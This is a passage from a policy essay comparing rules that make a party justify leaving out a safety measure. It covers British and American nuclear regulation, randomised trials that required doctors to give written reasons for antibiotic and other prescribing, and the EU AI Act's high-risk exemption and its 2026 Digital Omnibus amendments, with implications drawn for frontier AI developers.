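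The figures in his review allow a rough test of whether the law required the filters. The limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year, so the filters would spare a person about 0.0001 mSv a year. Under the standard model of radiation risk, each mSv adds 0.005 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The filters would therefore reduce that risk by one in 200 million for each year of exposure. Another example in the review implies a Treasury value of about £1.8 million per life, which makes the protection worth just under a penny per person per year.

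If 100,000 people each got the full benefit for 60 years, the total would be £54,000. With a disproportion factor of two, suitable for a low risk, the designers could have refused to spend more than £108,000. Even with a factor of ten, the limit would have been £540,000. This is only a rough guide, because the international body that sets radiation protection principles cautions against adding up tiny doses to predict deaths. Fingleton does not give the price of the filters, but an expensive change to a reactor's ventilation could easily cost more than this.

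If the NRC proposed the same filters for a licensed American plant, the proposal would probably fail before anyone considered the cost, because such a small gain is hardly a substantial increase in protection. Although both tests therefore point towards leaving the filters out, the British design included them.

The two tests produce different results when the benefit is larger. The table below applies both tests to a measure with a £10 million safety benefit, which both regulators accept as substantial. It assumes that the NRC considers a cost justified if it does not exceed the benefit.

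| Cost of the measure | Britain, low risk to the public (factor 2) | Britain, high risk to the public (factor 10) | United States, ordinary backfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 million | Adopt | Adopt | NRC can require it |
| £15 million | Adopt | Adopt | NRC cannot require it |
| £50 million | May omit | Adopt | NRC cannot require it |
| £120 million | May omit | May omit | NRC cannot require it |

At £15 million, the British and American rules give different results because of the disproportion factor, even if everyone accepts the same figures. Uncertainty about the benefit widens the gap, because doubt counts against the operator in Britain and against the regulator in America, as in the earlier example of the two defaults.

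Cost matters much less in both countries when the risks are most serious. The NRC could use the adequate protection exception to require even the £120 million measure. ONR does not let an operator justify an intolerable risk with a cost-benefit calculation, and expects a plant that poses such a risk to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative.

### Making the accused prove it

Section 40 is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, under which the prosecution normally has to prove its whole case. An MP, Mr Skeet, raised this objection in February 1975, within months of the Act, and asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975). The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what protective measures were practicable because the law required them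 to.

His answer is convincing where the employer weighed a measure at the time and kept a record, because the employer then only has to produce reasoning it should already have. It is weaker for a measure that nobody had thought of before the accident. Almost any precaution looks cheap after somebody has died, and the employer has to prove that this one was not, even though it never examined it.

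Criminal courts later reached conflicting decisions about section 40. The Court of Appeal upheld the reverse burden in *Davies* in December 2002, and the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof* says the judgment appears to have settled the conflict. The section remains in force, but it reverses the burden only on what was practicable, so prosecutors still have to prove the rest of the offence.

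The objection is much weaker against a rule that requires a company to persuade a regulator before it acts. A company that fails to persuade ONR may have to change its design or wait, but it is not convicted of a crime. Most proposals for frontier AI are for this kind of rule, and a legislature could adopt one without copying section 40.

### The cost objection

Fingleton says Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that overcautious regulation is one of the main reasons. He argues that the system punishes people for failures but doesn't reward them for savings. Operators expect adding another safety measure to take less effort than persuading the regulator that they don't need it, so they add it. He gives the filters as an example.

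In a second example from the same reactor, the company did argue. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of its type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing as good practice a 30 cm limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. Their alternatives included a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre structure, and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after the company had spent a lot of time and money defending it.

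The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility and won, saving about £94 million and nine months. British law evidently allows a well-argued omission, but many operators lack the expertise or confidence to argue for one. Fingleton adds that most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative, which makes it hard to show that a cost is out of proportion to a benefit.

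The list of expected measures can also grow when the danger has not. When one plant adopts a new safeguard, inspectors may treat it as good practice for the next, and designers may treat the inspectors' guidance as requirements. Dose targets tightened in a similar way. A 2006 update of the safety assessment principles lowered them because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. ONR's benchmark for a broadly acceptable dose to someone living near a plant is 0.02 mSv a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.7 mSv, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures. Defenders of the benchmark say inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for more. Fingleton replies that operators and inspectors both treat it as a target.

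Other evidence supports a milder version of the complaint. The Nuclear Institute, a professional body, told the review that the framework was mostly proportionate but that regulators sometimes applied it disproportionately. An earlier consultancy report, NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, urged ONR to learn more about the costs it imposes and to refine its guidance on gross disproportion. ONR responded that it had taken account of costs for many years, and that it would not consider arguments that fundamental safety principles or established good practices were too expensive. That position avoids a lot of argument, but it makes any mistake in the list of good practices more serious.

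Critics question the evidence for the stronger version. In *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025), campaign groups complained that the review's interim report claimed to be evidence-based but presented no evidence. The final report added case studies but does not directly cite the supporting material, in order to protect contributors, so readers cannot check what the filters cost or whether an inspector asked for them. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the drive to deregulate rests on assumption and plays down the safety risks.

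The most expensive example in the review comes from environmental law. EDF, the developer of the Hinkley Point C power station under construction in Somerset, has spent £700 million designing and installing measures to protect fish. Its modelling found that they would save 0.083 salmon, 18 allis shad and up to 528 twaite shad a year, along with a few other fish. Environmental rules require a developer's assessment to remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to a protected site, and courts have left little room to dismiss even very small effects. Nuclear safety law is milder, because an operator can at least argue that a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A duty to justify omissions can become extremely expensive when cost is not an acceptable reason, and the EU code for frontier AI does not include cost among its exceptions to outside testing.

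### How much the burden explains

Britain's high costs have other important causes, so they should not be attributed mainly to who has to justify what. Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995, and 22 years passed between that reactor's first chain reaction and the start of work at Hinkley Point C. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response to the review, says that most of the skilled workforce retired, changed industry or moved abroad during that gap. Fingleton also blames the number of separate regulators and the near-monopoly position of much of the industry, which gives companies little reason to fight unnecessary costs.

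The two countries' rules are also hard to compare directly. The British examples concern new designs and facilities, whereas the American backfit rule mainly protects plants that already have a licence. An American company seeking its first licence also has to satisfy the regulator. Britain requires operators to spend more on a measure than it is worth, while the United States requires the measure to bring a substantial gain, so the outcomes could differ even if both countries put the burden of proof on the same party.

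The burden of justification does help to explain what happens when the party that bears it would rather avoid an argument. A British designer in that position adds the filter, while an American regulator leaves the licensed plant as it is. Some British listed companies similarly comply with a governance provision that doesn't suit them because explaining a departure from it is too much trouble. Explaining is harder in the nuclear industry, because the reason has to persuade an expert who can reject it.

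The British cases suggest making it easier to give good reasons for leaving out a safety measure. Fingleton complains that regulators are often willing to say that something is "not good enough" but not what would be. The EU code's 20-day public call for evaluators is more helpful, because a developer knows in advance what sort of search will support the excuse that it could find nobody qualified.

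### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Fingleton's review, published in November 2025, made 47 recommendations. One would partly reverse the burden by making regulators explain why an operator should do more about small risks. The government would define which risks are broadly acceptable, and regulators would have to treat any risk at or below that level as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. Another recommendation would replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. Operators would still have to justify leaving a measure out, but they would weigh its cost against the likelihood and scale of the harm, and could also consider whether it would prevent a desirable activity.

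The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle but was more cautious about both. In March 2026 it said it would ask an expert panel to clarify what counts as a broadly acceptable risk, and left open the possibility of going further. It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to ensure that any change kept workers and the public protected, but it did not commit to abolishing the test. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), written by barristers for 39 Essex Chambers, asks how far the programme would change nuclear safety law and how much it would weaken the regulators' independence.

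Progress has been slow. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that by the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, with some clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late. The King's Speech in May had announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out the review's proposals, according to White & Case's *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK* (2026). ONR moved faster on matters that did not need legislation. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR told ministers in September it had revised its guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety arguments. ONR also plans to publish new safety assessment principles in December 2026, according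 to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

American reformers have concentrated on how companies get a licence. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) accompanied the new Part 53 regulations for licensing commercial plants of any reactor technology. In September a House committee unanimously advanced six further bills. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) lists their subjects as fuel-cycle licensing, mandatory hearings, independent technical review, NRC staffing and transparency. The backfit rule is not on that list. Staffing could still affect how the rule works, because an NRC with too few analysts would find it harder to prove that a new safety requirement is justified.

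## Antibiotic prescribing: trials of a required written reason

Neither the nuclear rules nor the British governance code isolates the effect of having to give reasons. Medicine has better evidence, because researchers have required randomly chosen doctors to explain their decisions and compared their behavior with that of doctors who didn't have to.

The best-known trial concerned antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza. Antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause most of these illnesses, and each needless course risks side effects and helps bacteria become resistant. Many doctors prescribe them anyway. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, points out that most earlier campaigns assumed doctors did not know the guidelines and tried to educate them. Such campaigns offer little to doctors who already know the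 guidelines.

### The trial

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, recruited 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All received some teaching on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months.

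Under "accountable justification", a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw a prompt asking for a reason in free text. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed that no justification had been given. If the clinician cancelled the order, no entry was made. The other two interventions did not involve written reasons. "Suggested alternatives" showed other treatments on screen, and "peer comparison" was a monthly email comparing the clinician's prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed least.

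The expected safety measure in these trials was to withhold the antibiotic, so a written reason for prescribing was a reason for leaving out the safety measure. Clinicians only had to explain their decision, and they could prescribe the antibiotic no matter what reason they gave.

| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
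|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

Requiring a written reason prevented about one needless prescription in every 14 visits. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could plausibly be less than half that size. Peer comparison, which required no justification, did nearly as well.

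Prescribing in the control practices fell by 11 points without any prompts, so about three-fifths of the fall under accountable justification would probably have happened anyway. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same interventions, found that inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but it could not link the fall to any of the three interventions.

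### After the prompts stopped

Linder and colleagues followed the clinicians for another year after the interventions ended, covering 7,489 visits. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been writing justifications, while in the control practices it continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of peer comparison lasted better. Inappropriate prescribing in that group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, still significantly below the control rate.

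If writing reasons had changed what the clinicians believed about antibiotics, more of the improvement should have lasted. Linder and colleagues suspected that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have led them to see themselves as careful prescribers. The clinicians were volunteers from selected practices, so others might have relapsed faster or slower. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports Linder's suggestion that clinics might keep the interventions permanently.

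### Later trials

A larger trial tested similar prompts on other kinds of unnecessary care. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 practices in one Chicago health system. For 18 months, half the practices received on-screen alerts about three habits: screening men over 75 for prostate cancer, testing older women's urine without a specific reason, and treating diabetes too aggressively in patients aged 75 or over. The alerts described the harms and appealed to professional norms. The alerts for the two kinds of test also included a prompt for a reason, which appeared in the patient's record under the heading "Testing Justification".

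Prostate testing ended up 8.7 per 100 patients lower than in practices that received only teaching, and urine testing 5.5 lower. Overtreatment of diabetes was only 1.4 lower. This may be because the diabetes alert, unlike the other two, did not ask for a written reason. Another possible reason is that taking a patient off an established drug is a bigger step than not ordering a test.

The two larger results also have weaknesses. An error in the randomisation gave the alerts to practices that were already ordering far more prostate tests, and unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average even without an alert. The urine measure counted a test as unnecessary if the clinician had recorded no relevant symptom, so a clinician could improve the figures by recording symptoms more carefully while ordering just as many tests. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell overtesting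 from poor documentation. The same problem arises with any duty to explain that applies only to cases with certain labels, because relabelling a case can be easier than justifying it.

A year after the alerts stopped, prostate testing had risen again and the small difference in diabetes treatment had vanished, but urine testing stayed lower, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). Persell said in Northwestern University's *Reducing Unnecessary Care With Electronic Alerts* that the effect on prostate testing "dissipates quickly over time".

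Results in intensive care have been less encouraging. *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* (Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of getting staff to set ventilators to smaller breaths, which protect the lungs. One required a written reason from anyone ordering larger breaths. Another required a written reason from respiratory therapists, who operate the ventilators, when they recorded delivering larger breaths. The third filled in the safer setting on the order form by default. Across 12 units and 4,412 patients, none produced a statistically significant improvement, although estimated use of the safer setting was only 47.1% to 57.8% across the trial's groups and could have risen considerably.

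PAIR Center's *Implementing Nudges to Promote Utilization of Low Tidal Volume Ventilation (INPUT) Study* reports that interviews with staff suggested experienced clinicians may already have had fixed habits. The strength of the evidence may also matter. Smaller breaths save lives in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, but the trial covered ventilated patients generally, and the benefit is less certain for patients without the syndrome. A clinician asked to justify larger breaths for one of those patients could give a more respectable reason than a doctor asked to justify antibiotics for a cold.

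*Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that came closest to testing a duty to justify an omission. Guidelines recommend offering comfort-focused care to patients with a poor prognosis. In one arm, clinicians had to record whether they had offered this care and, if not, why. Clinicians in a second arm were asked for a prognosis, and those in a third were asked for both. Clinicians completed the document for 75% of patients.

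The main outcome, length of hospital stay, did not change. In the group asked about the offer, orders for comfort care came after 3.6 days, compared with 4.5 under usual care, and more patients went on to a hospice (10.9% against 7.3%). We would expect both changes if more clinicians were making the offer. However, the trial had 22 secondary outcomes, and about one in 20 would look positive by chance at the usual threshold for significance.

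### Overriding drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with drug-safety alerts that require doctors to give reasons. The computer displays a warning when a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another or that the patient may be allergic to. In many systems, the doctor must enter a reason before the order can go ahead.

Doctors override most of these warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% in the studies it reviewed. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at US Veterans Affairs medical centres. The system required a reason for overriding alerts about the most serious interactions, but 53% of the responses gave none. Only about 20% of the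 reasons would have been useful to pharmacists checking the orders.

This record is worse than that of British listed companies, which gave no reason for about one in six departures. But an override can be the right decision. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) judged 53% of overrides appropriate on average. The figure was 92% for allergy warnings, many of which are based on old or inaccurate entries in the record, and 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. A doctor who has dismissed a long run of false alarms will probably dismiss the next warning quickly too, and type whatever clears it.

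We also can't tell from override rates whether asking for a reason helps. A doctor who overrides 90% of warnings when a reason is required might have overridden 95% without the requirement. The antibiotic trial does test this, because it counted prescriptions and had a control group. The alert studies are better evidence about the quality of the reasons. A duty to explain may stop some bad decisions while also filling the records with worthless reasons.

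### Reasons before and after a decision

A demand for reasons sometimes improves a decision and sometimes only produces an excuse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on people who expect to justify their judgements to others. Accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how people reached their judgements and has a legitimate reason to ask.

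In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested whether the effect of having to justify a view depends on when people commit to it. They asked people for their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know. People facing the unknown listener thought in more complex ways and gave more weight to the other side. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's. But people who had committed to a position before writing down their thoughts mostly defended it.

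This explains part of the difference between the antibiotic prompts and the drug alerts, but the match is imperfect. Both interrupt a doctor who has already started an order. But the antibiotic prompt always appeared in the same few situations, so after a week or two a doctor would know while still examining the patient that prescribing meant writing a reason. Drug alerts are harder to predict and often wrong, so doctors usually don't think about the reason until the order is nearly finished. Any colleague might also later open the record and read the antibiotic justification.

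Prompts can also work without improving doctors' reasoning. *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts* reports that opioid prescribing fell, and orders for naloxone, which reverses overdoses, rose substantially after a Californian health system added prompts to help doctors comply with a state opioid law. The paper suggests that the extra steps may have discouraged doctors from prescribing opioids. It also suggests that doctors may have changed their prescribing because they knew the organisation was monitoring them, as prescribing became safer even for patients who did not meet the prompts' criteria. The study was not randomised, so it cannot separate these effects. A randomised trial described in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is testing justification prompts for opioid prescriptions to patients at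 elevated risk of overdose.

### From doctors to AI developers

The nuisance of writing an explanation would have very little effect on an AI company. A minute of typing matters to a doctor with a full waiting room, but the cost of writing a few pages is trivial compared with the revenue from launching a model a month earlier. A duty to explain would have to influence a developer by making it fear what readers might do with the explanation, or by making its staff think harder.

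The second of these depends on who writes the reasons, and when. The doctor who makes the decision also signs the justification. In a company, executives may set the launch date and leave safety staff or lawyers to explain the missing test afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues found that people defended themselves when they had to explain a decision after it was made. Even before a decision, employees may write what their superiors want to read. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting with advertising agency staff and found that accountability sometimes led them to stress the information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. A developer that wanted better reasoning would ask for the reasons while it could still move the launch, and have someone outside the product team read them.

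Doctors also make the same small decision repeatedly, so they can learn to anticipate a prompt, and researchers can measure its effect across thousands of visits. A frontier developer makes only a few major releases a year, each somewhat different from the last. Each release gets far more public attention than a medical record, which might make a poor explanation more embarrassing. Researchers could not run a comparable trial on a handful of companies, so the size of any effect will be largely a matter of judgement.

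The greatest difference between the two cases may be that doctors have clearer guidelines. A doctor will usually find no good reason to treat a cold with antibiotics, so it is easier to cancel the order. Experts disagree about how much a particular safeguard on a frontier model is worth, so a developer can nearly always find a respectable argument for leaving it out. The antibiotic result is therefore most relevant to measures that the industry already accepts, such as publishing a safety report with a new model, and least relevant to new or disputed ones.

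## The EU AI Act: claiming exemption from the high-risk rules

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its rules do not apply yet. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job. A provider (a company that develops an AI system and sells it or uses it under its own name) can avoid these requirements by concluding that its system is not high-risk, but it has to write down its reasons first. Like the doctors in the antibiotic trials, the provider can then go ahead without anyone's approval, but an authority may later reject its reasons and fine it, a risk the doctors did not face.

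### The presumption and the four ways out

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including recruitment, law enforcement and border control. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk by default. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, examine the training data for bias, test the system before selling it and keep technical documentation. The provider of a recruitment tool checks its own compliance, without an outside body.

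Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. A provider can claim the exemption if its system meets any one of four conditions. The recruitment examples below are hypothetical.

| What the system is intended to do | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | File applications by vacancy number |
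| Improve the result of work that a person has already completed | Correct the grammar in a recruiter's letter |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Compare a department's latest shortlists with its earlier ones |
| Prepare for an assessment | Translate CVs before a recruiter reads them |

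None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work. A tool that ranks job applicants by suitability is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application and makes the final choice. Without this rule, the provider of almost any ranking tool could claim exemption by saying that the tool only prepares for a human decision.

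A provider also can't avoid the list by describing its product vaguely. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the system screening CVs.

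### One hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that files each job application under the right vacancy and puts applications with missing documents in a separate folder. The tool does not score applicants, so the company concludes that the tool performs a narrow procedural task.

Under Article 6(4), the company must document this assessment before the tool goes on sale. The article sets no length or format for the document, and the company hands it over only if a national authority asks. Article 49(2) also requires the company to register itself and the tool in an EU database before the tool goes on sale.

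Suppose recruiters never open the separate folder. The tool is then in effect rejecting people, perhaps including some whose certificates it failed to recognise. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If the authority has "sufficient reason" to consider the tool high-risk, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the company's claim. The authority can also use the database to decide which claims to check.

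If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it must order the company to comply with the high-risk rules. A company that doesn't comply in time faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the tool or take it off the market. The company also faces a fine if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules. Article 80 provides no fine for an honest mistake that the company corrects in time. A careful written assessment therefore helps the company even if its conclusion is wrong, because it is evidence of good faith.

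The presumption puts the burden on the provider, but the provider can meet it for the time being by writing the assessment. The claim then stands until an authority finds a reason to doubt it, investigates and concludes the opposite. Unlike a British nuclear operator, which has to satisfy inspectors who expect to see its reasons, the seller of a hiring tool may never hear from an inspector.

The exemption also makes a bad claim harder to discover. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system as the basis for a decision that significantly affects them. The right does not cover exempt systems, so an applicant whose form went into the unread folder may never learn what happened to it.

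If a frontier developer sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would usually take the national authority's place. The AI Office can inspect premises and order the developer to explain its system. If the developer ignores a formal order for information, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on non-compliance, so the public could read why it rejected a claim of exemption even if the developer had never published its reasons.

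### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

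Providers that claim the exemption must still register, but they no longer have to publish their reasons. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted two of the nine items in the database entry: a short summary of the grounds for the claim and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, so the hiring tool's provider would have to cite a narrow procedural task but not explain why setting some applications aside counts as one.

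Parliament and the Council explain their reasons in a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles of the amending law. They considered registration "crucial" for effective market surveillance and public accountability, but wanted to make it cheaper and more proportionate. They pointed out that exempt systems do not pose a significant risk, and that the provider must still document its assessment and show it to an authority on request.

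The argument about risk is circular. A system enters the database as exempt because its provider considers the risk insignificant, and the summary would have helped outsiders check that judgment. Omitting the summary also saves the provider very little work, since it has to write the full assessment anyway and could have taken a few sentences from it. The argument about access is better, because an authority with doubts can still obtain the full reasons. But the authority needs a reason to investigate, and the journalists, trade unions and applicants who might have alerted it now have less information.

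The published summaries might not have been very good. British listed companies have published explanations for decades, and many of these are still stock phrases. But even a stock phrase could help an authority decide which entries in a long list to examine first.

Outsiders see even less about systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Entries for these systems go into a non-public part of the database, and Article 49(4) does not include the condition claimed for exemption among the items recorded there.

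The wider dispute over the Omnibus was about how much regulation companies should face. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presented the amendments as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported for the German site netzpolitik.org that the deal would weaken some rules for industry and delay them considerably. The changes to registration are close to cosmetic, because the duty to register remains and the saving is small, but the new dates matter much more.

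### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Parliament and the Council said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for the rules. Those are good reasons for a delay, since a provider can't easily follow standards that don't exist, and a claim for exemption means little without an authority to check it.

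The delay covers Article 6 but not Article 49, so the duty to register exempt systems has formally applied since August 2026. But this duty falls on providers that have used the exception in Article 6(3), which does not apply until December 2027, so it seems to bind no one before then. The number of exemptions registered in this period would be a poor guide to how many providers will eventually claim one. Once the rules apply, researchers should at least be able to use the database to count the public claims under each of the four conditions.

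Many systems will not need the exemption. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to keep later units of the same type and model outside the high-risk rules. A company could therefore launch an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without complying with those rules or giving a reason. If it intends the tool for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030.

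The backfit rule gives American nuclear plants similar protection, but their regulator can still impose a new requirement that it can justify. Authorities have no such option under Article 111(2), which also gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards, including some that would make the system safer.

### The classification guidelines

Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

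The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But under Article 80, authorities must use the guidelines when they evaluate a claim, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk. Secure Privacy advises that a decision to depart from them "needs a reasoned file behind it". In practice this may work much like comply or explain, except that the authority reading the explanation can order the provider to change its product.

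The Commission can also add or loosen a condition for exemption, but only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if it has equally good evidence that doing so is necessary to maintain the level of protection. To add a new use to Annex III, it has to show that the risk is at least as great as that of the systems already listed. A provider therefore has to explain why a listed system is safe enough to exempt, while the Commission has to justify extending the list to cover unforeseen dangers.

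### When the authority must justify an exception

Article 46 covers systems that are acknowledged to be high-risk but are needed urgently. Normally a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements, before selling the system or putting it into use. A market surveillance authority can allow a system to be sold or used before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. During a flood, for example, an emergency service might want new software that decides which calls to answer first.

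The applicant must justify the request, and the authority must conclude that the system meets the requirements. The permission lasts only for a limited period, while the assessment continues. The authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If a member state objects, or the Commission considers the permission unjustified, the Commission consults those involved and decides. If it decides against the permission, the authority must withdraw it.

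Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission in an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life. They must ask for permission during or after its use, without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

Article 46 therefore sets a much heavier burden than Article 6(3). A provider that admits its system is high-risk and wants to postpone one procedure must persuade an authority, whose decision other governments can challenge. If it instead denies this, it can skip both the procedure and the requirements the procedure checks by writing an assessment that perhaps nobody will read. This is reasonable if the system is not high-risk, but it gives a provider with a doubtful case a strong reason to claim the exemption.

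### Exemptions that need no reason

Article 2 excludes some activities from the Act altogether, and a company does not have to file anything to benefit.

| Route out of the high-risk rules | Who must give a reason | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that a listed system is not high-risk, Article 6(3) | The provider, in writing, before sale or use | An authority, afterwards |
| Temporary permission without a finished assessment, Article 46 | The applicant and the authority | The authority, then the Commission |
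| Research, testing and development before sale or use, Article 2(8) | Nobody | No reason to review |
| Systems and models made and used only for scientific research and development, Article 2(6) | Nobody | No reason to review |
| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, Article 2(3) | Nobody | No reason to review |

An authority could still argue that an exclusion does not apply, but it would have to discover the activity without a document or database entry.

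There is a good case for excluding early research from the Act. A developer may not know what its product will do until it has built and tested it, and justifying every experiment in writing would take far more work than justifying every product. Most experiments also affect nobody outside the company. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might affect outsiders, so the company in the earlier example could not rely on Article 2(8) if it tried its tool on real applicants.

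### Models used only inside a company

Keeping an AI system in-house does not by itself exempt it from the high-risk rules. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. An employer that builds a tool to sort its own job applications is therefore a provider and must assess and register the tool as a seller would.

On a plain reading, however, a developer that keeps a frontier model for its own engineers can let them use it to write software or run experiments for months without writing an assessment or telling an authority that the model exists. Those uses are not among the purposes listed in Annex III. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it to others commercially. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used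 for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

A model that writes code for a company's commercial products is arguably in service, even if the company still describes it as under development. Article 2(8) does not require a developer to record when testing ended and ordinary use began, so an authority would struggle to determine later when the model entered service.

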